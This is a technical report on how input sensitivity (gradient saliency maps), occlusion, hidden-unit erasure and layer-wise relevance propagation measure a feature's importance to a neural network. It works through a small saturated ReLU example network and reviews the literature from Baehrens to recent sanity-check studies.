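# Input Sensitivity and Hidden-Layer Occlusion as Measures of How Much a Feature Matters to a Neural Network

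## What it means for a feature to matter to a network's output

Input sensitivity and hidden-layer occlusion are two ways of measuring how much a feature matters to a neural network's output. A feature here is either an input value, such as a pixel, or a quantity that the network computes internally. Input sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes very slightly. Hidden-layer occlusion is the change in the output when a researcher overwrites an internal quantity, often with zero, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Both methods give one number per feature, and researchers often call either number "importance", so the two are easy to confuse.

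### Inputs, layers and the output score

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into an output through a series of simple steps. The list holds pixel values for an image classifier, or word embeddings (vectors that represent words) for a network that processes text. The space of all such lists is called the data space. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write a trained deep network as a chain of functions, one per layer, each taking the previous layer's result as its input.

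The layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. One number computed in a hidden layer is a unit, and its value on a given input is its activation. The activation of unit $j$ is

$$a_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

where the $a_i$ are the activations in the layer below, the weights $w_{ij}$ and the bias $b_j$ are numbers that training has fixed, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (Without some such function the whole network would collapse into a single weighted sum, and most of the difficulties in this subject would disappear with it.) The space of activations of a hidden layer is its feature space. In VGG16, an image classifier that turns up in many of these experiments, the data space covers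 224 by 224 pixels, and the first fully connected layer, in which every unit takes input from every unit below, has 4,096 units.

Explaining a network's output requires choosing a single number to explain. A classifier computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score before this conversion. They were generating images to maximise the score for one class, and pointed out that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall. Likewise, a pixel might seem to matter to "dog" only because it lowers the score for "cat". The output score in what follows is therefore usually the value before conversion, though some of the experiments use probabilities.

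The last concept we need is the derivative of the score with respect to a feature. Suppose one feature changes by a small amount while the others stay fixed, and we divide the change in the score by the change in the feature. The derivative is the value this ratio approaches as the change in the feature shrinks to zero. If the derivative is 4, raising the feature by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.004. The score may change at a different rate when the feature rises by 10 or drops to zero.

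A unit can be very active on an input and still contribute next to nothing to the score in question, so picking the units with the largest activations is not a reliable way to find the ones that matter. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) tested this on VGG16 in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. For a given class of image, they kept some of the units in one layer, set the rest to zero, and counted how many images of the class the network still recognised. When they picked units by derivative, as few as 1% of the layer could match the full network. Picking by average activation took at least half the layer to do the same, and with sets of around 1% the network recognised no images of the class.

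### Nudging, crediting and removing

A feature can matter to a network's output in at least three senses. Sensitivity is how fast the score changes when the feature changes slightly. Relevance is how much of the score belongs to the feature when the whole score is divided among all the features. Reliance is how the score changes when the feature is no longer available.

The difference between sensitivity and relevance is easiest to see in a linear model, the example Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) use in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. The model's score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$. The sensitivity to feature $p$ depends only on the weight $w_p$ (some versions take its absolute value or its square). A natural choice of relevance is $w_p x_p$, which also depends on the feature's value.

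Suppose a linear model has two features, with weights 2 and 0.5 and values 0 and 10, so its score is 5. The sensitivities are 2 and 0.5, so the model is four times as sensitive to the first feature. The relevances are 0 and 5, so the second feature accounts for the whole score. These results are consistent because a change in the first feature would have a larger effect on the score, even though that feature is absent from this input and contributes nothing to it.

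Samek and colleagues show the same thing with a photograph that a network classifies as "scooter". The sensitivity map highlights areas of empty street. Those pixels are not evidence of a scooter, but the map correctly highlights them because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the scooter score. The relevance map highlights the scooter-like structures that are actually in the photograph.

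Reliance in the linear model depends on the value that replaces the feature, and every occlusion result depends on a similar choice. If the replacement value is zero, removing a feature lowers the score by $w_p x_p$, which is exactly its relevance. If the replacement value is instead the feature's average across the data, and the first feature averages 4, removing that feature changes its value from 0 to 4 and raises the score from 5 to 13. A feature with no relevance then has the largest effect on the score, because its absence was informative.

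In a real network, relevance and reliance also differ because only reliance concerns what would happen if something changed. *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey by Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), describes relevance as measuring the strength of the connection between input and output without changing the input or the network. Suppose two units carry the same information, and either is enough to produce the full output. A fair division of credit gives each unit half, yet removing one leaves the output unchanged.

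The distinction is easy to lose in practice. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends layer-wise relevance propagation for finding which variables a network "relies on". This procedure passes the score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer. It may well be a good guide to which variables the network relies on, but showing this requires removing the variables and observing how the output changes.

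Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this kind of removal with images by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball". This is direct evidence that the classifier needed the face, though some of the drop could have occurred because a dog with a grey square for a face is also unlike anything in the training data.

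### Two choices that often travel together

Sensitivity is a derivative, so it measures the effect of a very small change to a feature, while occlusion removes the feature completely. Researchers can make either change in the input or in a hidden layer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, classify methods by technique and by target, and argue that researchers who study inputs and researchers who study internal components have been using much the same techniques under different names. Their classification also includes training data as a target, but the two techniques and two targets considered here give four combinations.

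| | Data space | Feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative (very small change) | Saliency map | Internal influence |
| Occlusion (complete replacement) | Occlusion sensitivity | Representation erasure |

Simonyan and colleagues compute a saliency map by differentiating the class score with respect to each pixel. Zeiler and Fergus measure occlusion sensitivity by covering part of the image with a grey square. Leino and colleagues measure internal influence by cutting the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part, $h$, turns the input into the layer's activations, and the upper part, $g$, turns those activations into the output. Their measure is the derivative of $g$ with respect to one activation, averaged over the inputs the researcher wants to explain. If the cut is at the input, $h$ leaves the input unchanged and the measure is an ordinary input derivative. The two columns of the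 table therefore show the same operation at different depths.

For the remaining cell, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set a single hidden unit to zero and recorded how much worse the network did at predicting the correct label. They did the same to individual dimensions of the word embeddings, which count as data space, so their method also covers both columns. The method in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) covers both as well, since it first removes patches of pixels and then extends the procedure to units in any layer.

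Relevance propagation has no cell because it neither nudges a feature nor removes one. Attribution patching, which Zhang and colleagues list among the gradient methods for internal components, belongs in the upper-right cell, although it estimates the result of an occlusion by multiplying the derivative by the size of a proposed replacement.

The columns also differ in the access they require. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that occluding inputs requires only the ability to run the model. Overwriting a hidden unit requires access to the model's internals, so the methods in the right-hand column can't be used on a model available only through its outputs.

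"Sensitivity" usually means the top left cell of the table and "feature-space perturbation" the bottom right, so comparing them changes two things at once. For example, a saliency map might concentrate on a small patch of pixels, while erasing the units of a late layer one at a time barely changes the output. The slope at this input may be a poor guide to the effect of full removal, or it may be a good guide and the network has spread the information from that patch over many units by the late layer. These two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

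Separating the explanations requires holding one choice fixed while varying the other. Li and colleagues applied the same occlusion at several depths of a network that labels parts of speech. They found a few dominant dimensions at the input, and lower, more even importance scores in the higher layers. Because the technique was the same throughout, this difference comes from where it was applied. To isolate the effect of the size of the change, one would instead compute both a derivative and an occlusion score for the same units on the same inputs.

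### A note on names

The word "sensitivity" is used inconsistently in this literature. In this report it always means a derivative, as it does in *SmoothGrad* (2017), which calls the gradient of a class score a "sensitivity map". But Zeiler and Fergus gave their grey-square experiment the heading "Occlusion Sensitivity" and described it as a sensitivity analysis, and the name has stuck even though the method uses no derivative. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses it for the standard algorithm, which occludes the image by multiplying it by a mask, runs the model again and records the proportional fall in the output.

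"Sensitivity" is also the name of an axiom. Ras and colleagues describe it in their account of integrated gradients, a method that accumulates derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. The axiom requires that if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a nonzero score. A sensitivity map based on plain derivatives can violate this axiom.

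Two papers from 2015 discuss sensitivity analysis at some length and are easy to cite as sources for it, but neither recommends it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed relevance propagation as an alternative and wrote that derivatives at the prediction point are "not useful for achieving our aim". Their aim was to divide the score among the pixels, so this complaint is narrower than it may sound. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested sensitivity maps against other methods on three image collections and concluded that relevance propagation gave the better explanations.

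The survey by Ras and colleagues is inconsistent about relevance propagation, the method introduced by Bach and colleagues. It first lists their work among gradient-based methods that evaluate the sensitivity of the output, but a few pages later it correctly describes relevance propagation as representing relevance "rather than measuring sensitivity". The paper by Simonyan and colleagues is the right source to cite for the input derivative.

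### The example network

The rest of this report works through its measures on one small network, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. The first hidden layer has three units:

$$h_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) = 3$$

$$h_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) = 2.5$$

$$h_C = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) = 0.1$$

A further unit adds two of these together:

$$u = h_A + h_B = 5.5$$

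The output score is

$$y = u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 2) + 10\,h_C = 5.5 - 3.5 + 1 = 3$$

The first two terms of $y$ cap the contribution of $u$ to the score at 2. While $u$ is below 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 2)$ is zero and $u$ counts in full. Above 2, the subtraction cancels any further increase. Here $u$ is 5.5, so the feature is saturated, meaning it has already had its full effect and small changes to it do not change the score.

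The network also contains a simple case of redundancy, since $h_A$ and $h_B$ both carry the value of $x_1$, with an offset of 0.5 between them. The other route to the output runs from $x_2$ through $h_C$. The activation of $h_C$ is tiny, but its weight of 10 turns an activation of 0.1 into 1 point of the score, and its contribution has no cap.

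## Sensitivity in data space

Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes the derivatives of the output score with respect to all the input values together. It works back from the output score to the input, using the chain rule at each layer to turn derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs.

### The backward pass

An image classifier like VGG16 consists mostly of three kinds of step, and Samek and colleagues give a backward rule for each. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the score with respect to the $j$-th output of a step.

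In a linear step, $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, a small change in $a_i$ changes $z_j$ by $w_{ij}$ times as much. The derivative of the score with respect to $a_i$ is therefore

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j$$

and the bias plays no part. Convolution is a linear step in which the same small grid of weights slides across the image, so it follows the same rule.

A ReLU passes $g_j$ back unchanged if its input was positive and passes back zero if it was negative. At exactly zero the function has a corner and therefore no derivative, and Simonyan and colleagues treat the derivative there as zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of a layer. In the backward pass, that activation receives all of $g_j$ and the others receive zero, even those that were only slightly smaller.

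The input affects these rules only by determining which ReLUs are on and which activations max pooling selects. While these stay the same, the network's output is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the derivatives are the weights. When they change, the derivatives can jump. Samek and colleagues therefore expect sensitivity maps to be strongly local. They expect a map to show mostly what would make a given car look more or less like a car, and only a few of the features that make it a car.

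A pixel in a colour image has three values, so it also has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's score, and Samek and colleagues also tried the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For derivatives of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, these give 0.5 and about 0.55. Both methods discard the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the network's output.

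Whether to keep the derivative's sign depends on the images. *SmoothGrad* reports that taking absolute values gives clearer pictures for photographs, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give derivatives of opposite sign. Handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection are always white on black, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class and the sign is worth keeping.

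### Averaging over a data set

To score a feature for the model as a whole, researchers average over many inputs. Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, trace this version to work by Zurada and colleagues in 1994, who wanted to delete inputs that a network did not need, and to Kjems and colleagues, who turned the scores into maps for brain imaging. The score of feature $i$ is the mean squared derivative over $N$ inputs:

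$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(n)}\big)\right)^2$$

Squaring stops positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, but it also discards the sign. Koyamada and colleagues showed that, as a result, the standard map for a network that recognises digits could not separate strokes whose presence marks a digit from strokes whose absence marks it. They recovered the distinction by searching for the combination of pixels to which the network was most sensitive. In that combination, the two kinds of stroke have opposite signs.

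The average can also hide a feature that matters on only a few inputs, as Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*. Suppose a feature has a derivative of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Its root mean squared derivative is 1, so it ranks below a feature whose derivative is 1.5 everywhere. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore compute a family of averages for each feature, from the ordinary mean up to the maximum, and plot them as a curve. The first feature's curve ends at 10, while the second's stays at 1.5.

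### From molecules to photographs

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that data point (the list of derivatives with respect to every input). For classifiers that give only a label, they fitted a smooth imitation of the classifier and differentiated that.

Their largest test used a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. They described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained the model on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for 4,512 others. They then ranked the substructures by average derivative. Nine of the ten substructures known to promote mutations ranked near the top, and the tenth was rare in the data. The five substructures known to counteract those ten had an average rank of 138 out of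 142.

Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but in steroids the individual gradients with respect to the epoxide feature were just below zero. Toxicologists had also known since 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. This is good evidence that the gradients reflected real chemistry, though the model was a Gaussian process and not a neural network. Epoxides can only be added whole, so using the gradient to predict the effect of adding one is an extrapolation.

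Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image classifiers. Their use of the raw class score instead of the probability also helps, because a probability flattens out as it approaches 1, so its derivatives shrink on the images the network classifies most confidently. They interpreted the result as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and expected those pixels to lie on the object.

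To test this, they used the saliency maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. They took the pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and those with the lowest as samples of the background, then used a colour segmentation algorithm to label the rest. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions. Their own entry from the year before, also trained on marked positions, had an error rate of 50.0%. The maps clearly contain information about where the object is, but the segmentation algorithm accounts for some of the result.

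### Derivatives in the example network

The output score of the example network is

$$y = u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 2) + 10\,h_C = 3$$

The backward pass starts with $u$, which is 5.5. The ReLU is on, so $u$ reaches the score by two routes with derivatives of 1 and −1, which sum to 0. The derivative is therefore also 0 for everything that feeds into $u$, including $h_A$, $h_B$ and $x_1$. On the route that doesn't pass through $u$, the derivative with respect to $h_C$ is 10. The ReLU between $x_2$ and $h_C$ is also on, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 10.

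| Input | Value | Derivative | Fall in score when set to zero | Derivative × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $x_1$ to zero makes $h_A$, $h_B$ and $u$ zero, and the score falls from 3 to 1. Setting $x_2$ to zero removes the last term, and the score falls from 3 to 2. Losing $x_1$ therefore lowers the score twice as much as losing $x_2$, even though anyone who took the derivatives as a measure of reliance would conclude that only $x_2$ matters.

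The derivative misses $x_1$ because $x_1$ is saturated. The score doesn't change until $x_1$ drops below 1.25, where $u$ falls under the cap of 2, and the derivative at 3 doesn't reflect changes that far away. The derivative overstates $x_2$ because the slope is steep but $x_2$ is only 0.1 from zero, so reducing it to zero lowers the score only a little.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) make the same point in general terms in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*. If each feature's score is its squared derivative, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is, not how large its value is. In the example, the feature scores add up to 100, while the output score is 3.

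Baehrens and colleagues recognised that a point in the middle of a cluster can sit exactly at the peak of the class probability, where every first derivative is zero. They proposed using second derivatives there to find the direction in which the probability falls fastest. This works on a rounded peak, but they noted that it fails where the function is flat. The example network is flat in $x_1$ around 3, so its second derivative with respect to $x_1$ is also zero there.

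### Multiplying the derivative by the input

A common correction is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input. This fixes the error for $x_2$, since $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ is exactly how much the output falls when $x_2$ is removed. The error for $x_1$ remains, because $0 \times 3$ is still 0. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) make this objection with a similar saturated network, and point out that the multiplication implicitly compares the input with an input of all zeros.

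The two products in the table add up to 1, but the score is 3. The missing 2 comes from the bias of −2 inside the ReLU that imposes the cap. Montavon and colleagues show that the products do add up to the score in a ReLU network with no biases, so in that case derivative times input divides the whole score among the features.

Biases also make the product jump. At $x_1 = 1.24$ the derivative is 2 and the product is 2.48. At $x_1 = 1.26$ the cap applies and the product is 0, although the score rises only from 2.98 to 3. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a similar jump in a single ReLU with a bias of −10, where the product goes from 0 to just over 10 as the input passes 10.

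Multiplying the gradient by the input causes a further problem for images, which *SmoothGrad* illustrates with a black ball on a white background. If zero encodes black, the product is zero at every pixel of the ball, however much the classifier depends on those pixels. The multiplication also makes the map look sharper, but part of that sharpness comes from the image itself.

### Noise and smoothing

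Plain gradient maps of photographs look like scattered dots that cluster loosely around the object. A few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, and *SmoothGrad* recommends capping values at about the 99th percentile, because otherwise the map can be almost entirely black.

The dots might mean that the network responds to scattered pixels. *SmoothGrad* proposes instead that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, so their values at any one image are partly accidental. To check this, Smilkov and colleagues gradually moved one image towards a slightly noisy copy that a human could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably.

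Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M$ is the ordinary gradient map and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range gave the best-looking maps, and more than 50 samples made little visible difference. The maps were judged entirely by eye, partly on whether the highlights fell on the object, so a map can be rated well even if the network was using the background.

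*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that if the derivatives are averaged with their signs, the smoothed map is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network. This version's score for an input is the original network's average score over noisy copies of that input.

Blurring brings in some information from further away, but it may not be enough to overcome saturation. With noise of standard deviation 1 on both inputs of the example network, the average derivative is about 0.07 for $x_1$ and 5.4 for $x_2$. The noise rarely takes $x_1$ below 1.25, where its derivative becomes nonzero. It takes $x_2$ below zero nearly half the time, where the ReLU blocks the derivative.

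### The sanity checks

By 2018 there were many variants of the gradient map, and researchers often chose between them by appearance. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

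Plain gradients passed both tests because they changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at every ReLU during the backward pass, produces unusually crisp pictures but failed. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Adebayo and colleagues tested derivative times input by randomising a network's layers, starting from the top. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after they had randomised many layers, because multiplying a picture by noise leaves something that resembles the picture. But the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random.

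Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the failure of guided backpropagation might be due to the images. When a picture contains only a digit, a map from any network, trained or untrained, may well highlight the digit. They therefore built images in which only one part determined the label. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso in the trained network but covered both photographs in an untrained one.

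Both methods pass on these tasks, so the checks can't show which is better. They rule out a map that ignores the network, but a map can depend on the weights and still be a poor measure of how much the network relies on each feature. In the example network, the derivatives come directly from the weights, yet the derivative for $x_1$ is 0.

### Gradient maps since 2025

The sanity checks are now routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, randomises a new image classifier layer by layer and reports that its saliency maps change as they should. SmoothGrad is still used with nearly its original settings. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 samples, and says it is still uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps reflects real features of the model or comes from the method.

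*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) links the fine-grained speckle in a gradient map to sharp variation in the function the network computes, and identifies ReLU networks as particularly prone to it. On this account, the speckle is a property of the model, so smoothing it away makes the map simpler but somewhat less faithful.

Training can also change the maps. Adversarial training shows a network inputs that have undergone small changes designed to make it fail. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that ordinary training gives noisy gradient maps, while adversarial training gives sparse ones, even as the permitted changes become very small. If every input may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest change in the score is approximately

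$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so training against such changes penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives. A penalty of this form tends to push many of them to zero. The proof covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, but the experiments also show the sum falling under adversarial training.

The formula for the map is the same before and after adversarial training, so at least some of the noise must come from the network. That noise probably reflects real sensitivity to scattered pixels, which adversarial training removes. But this doesn't make the maps of ordinary networks stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes plain gradients as simple and efficient but noisy, and notes that people can manipulate gradient-based explanations without changing the predicted label. Its remedies, like those in much of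 this newer work, apply during training, so they are of little use for explaining an existing network.

### What the derivative is good for

One practical reason to use the derivative is that it takes little computation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and one backward pass gives the derivative for all of them. Occluding the pixels one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network.

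The derivative also needs no replacement value, which for a pixel is often an arbitrary choice. It describes the network at the real input, so it can't be an artefact of showing the network a strange image. (Smoothing gives up some of this advantage, since it requires a noise level and evaluates the network on noisy images.)

The derivative is the right measure for questions about small changes. Suppose someone wants to raise the example network's score by 0.1. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 is enough, while no small change to $x_1$ has any effect. Occlusion ranks $x_1$ first, so someone relying on it would change the wrong input.

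Baehrens and colleagues used gradients in this way on handwritten digits. They took images that a classifier had labelled "two" and altered them step by step along the gradient towards "eight". In some cases the missing strokes of an eight appeared, which showed what to add to change the label. When they tried the reverse, some eights never became twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights and the gradient computed at the starting image became unreliable after several steps.

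## Relevance propagation and region perturbation in the work of Bach and Samek

Bach and colleagues set out to divide a classifier's score among the pixels of an image. They took a score of zero to mean the classifier was undecided, so they sought to explain the full difference between zero and the actual score. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), is more closely related to the derivative than their objection to derivatives suggests. How closely depends on how LRP handles the network's biases.

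### The objection to derivatives

In their 2015 comparison of heatmaps, Samek and colleagues summarized the objection that a derivative shows what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car.

Bach and colleagues gave two reasons. First, a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. For example, adding 100 to a score everywhere changes every value but no derivative. Second, the gradient need not point towards the decision boundary, where the score is zero. It may lead to a nearby peak or trough where the score still has the same sign, in which case it does little to explain why the score is above zero.

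One remedy is to find a nearby input $x_0$ with a score of zero, take the derivatives there, and multiply each by the difference between $x$ and $x_0$. Bach and colleagues considered this but found such points hard to choose. A local search can return an image that looks identical to the original, and a straight line towards an image of another class passes through images unlike any real photograph. LRP avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need a second input.

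Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call sensitivity scores local attribution and scores like those of LRP global attribution, and treat them as solutions to different tasks. But they think an explanation should usually be global, describing the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline.

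### Dividing the score layer by layer

LRP starts with the output score and works back to the input, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. The total must stay the same from layer to layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 is the input. This is the conservation rule.

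Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the score among the features. For example, if the two features of a linear model contribute 4 and −1 to a score of 3, dividing the score in proportion to the absolute contributions gives 2.4 and 0.6, while using the contributions themselves gives 4 and −1. Both pairs add up to 3. Bach and colleagues reject the first kind of rule because it makes a feature that lowers the score look like evidence for the class. Conservation is also weak evidence that a method works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods that satisfy conservation pass trivially when researchers use it as a quality test.

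The basic LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to what each unit contributed in the forward pass. Let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, and let $z_j$ be the total input to $j$. Unit $i$ then receives the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ of $R_j$, the relevance of $j$. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, its total input is 0.01 and the shares are 500 and −499.

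The epsilon rule adds a stabiliser $\varepsilon$ to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shares in this example shrink to 250 and −249.5. They add up to 0.5 because the stabiliser has absorbed the other half of the relevance, and a very large $\varepsilon$ would absorb nearly all of it.

The alpha-beta rule avoids this leak by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

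$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Samek and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. If a unit with relevance 2 has inputs of 3 and −1, this setting assigns them relevances of 4 and −2, while the basic rule assigns 3 and −1. Their 2016 summary of the method puts a minus sign before $\beta$ in the formula, so the same setting appears there as $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

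LRP passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged and, at a max-pooling step, assigns it to the largest activation. LRP needs no derivatives, so it also works on networks with discontinuous activation functions.

The sign of a relevance shows whether part of an image counts for or against a class. Samek and colleagues used LRP to explain the network's score for "9" on an image of a handwritten 3. The gap at the upper left, where a 9 would close its loop, counted against a 9, while the gap at the lower left counted in favour.

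### When the epsilon rule is derivative times input

Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the epsilon rule gives exactly the derivative multiplied by the input. The proof assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore and that the total input includes the bias, $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, as in the original formula of Bach and colleagues.

The argument works backwards from the output. Suppose the relevance of each unit $j$ in some layer equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to it, so that $R_j = a_j g_j$. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1. The share that unit $i$ receives from unit $j$ is

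$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j g_j$$

When a ReLU is on, its output equals its input, so $a_j = z_j$ and the two cancel. When it is off, $a_j$ is zero and so is the share. Adding up the remaining terms gives

$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \mathrm{on}} w_{ij}\,g_j$$

Backpropagation computes this sum as the derivative with respect to $a_i$, so the relevance of unit $i$ is its activation times that derivative. The same step repeats down to the input.

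The cancellation requires the denominator to equal the ReLU's actual input, which it does if the rule includes the bias in the denominator or if all the biases are zero. If the network has nonzero biases and the rule omits them, as the formula given by Samek and colleagues does, the share keeps a factor of $a_j/(z_j - b_j)$ and the result is no longer the derivative times the input.

For other activation functions, Ancona and colleagues show that the rule replaces the function's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input. This is reasonable for the hyperbolic tangent, which outputs 0 when its input is 0. But a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio becomes very large for inputs near 0. In their experiments, the resulting maps put most of the relevance on a few features and were not meaningful.

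### Two treatments of bias in the example network

In the example network, the score of 3 is the sum of $u = 5.5$, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 2) = -3.5$ and $10\,h_C = 1$. The first step of LRP is the same under both treatments because the output has no bias. Each term receives a relevance equal to its value. The relevance of $10\,h_C$ passes through $h_C$ to $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives 1 under either treatment.

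The treatments differ at the ReLU that imposes the cap. Its inputs are $u = 5.5$ and a bias of −2, which add up to 3.5, and its relevance is −3.5. With the bias in the denominator, the amount it passes back to $u$ is

$$\frac{5.5}{3.5} \times (-3.5) = -5.5$$

This cancels the 5.5 that $u$ received directly, so $u$ and therefore $x_1$ end up with zero. The bias receives the remaining 2. If we leave out the bias, $u$ is the only input to the ReLU and receives all of its −3.5. The total for $u$ is then $5.5 - 3.5 = 2$, of which about 1.09 goes to $h_A$ and 0.91 to $h_B$, and then all of it goes to $x_1$.

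| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, biases in the denominator | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Epsilon rule, biases left out | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Fall in score when the input is set to zero | 2 | 1 | |

In this network, LRP's epsilon rule therefore escapes saturation only if it leaves the biases out of the denominator. With the biases included, it is equivalent to derivative times input and misses the contribution of $x_1$ in the same way. Leaving them out also removes the jump that derivative times input makes where the cap begins. The relevance of $x_1$ then rises smoothly from 1.98 to 2 as $x_1$ goes from 1.24 to 1.26.

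The alpha-beta rule in the third row uses only positive contributions, so it leaves out the negative biases and the cap's subtraction. It divides the score in the ratio 5.5 to 1. It assigns $x_1$ some relevance, but too much to match occlusion.

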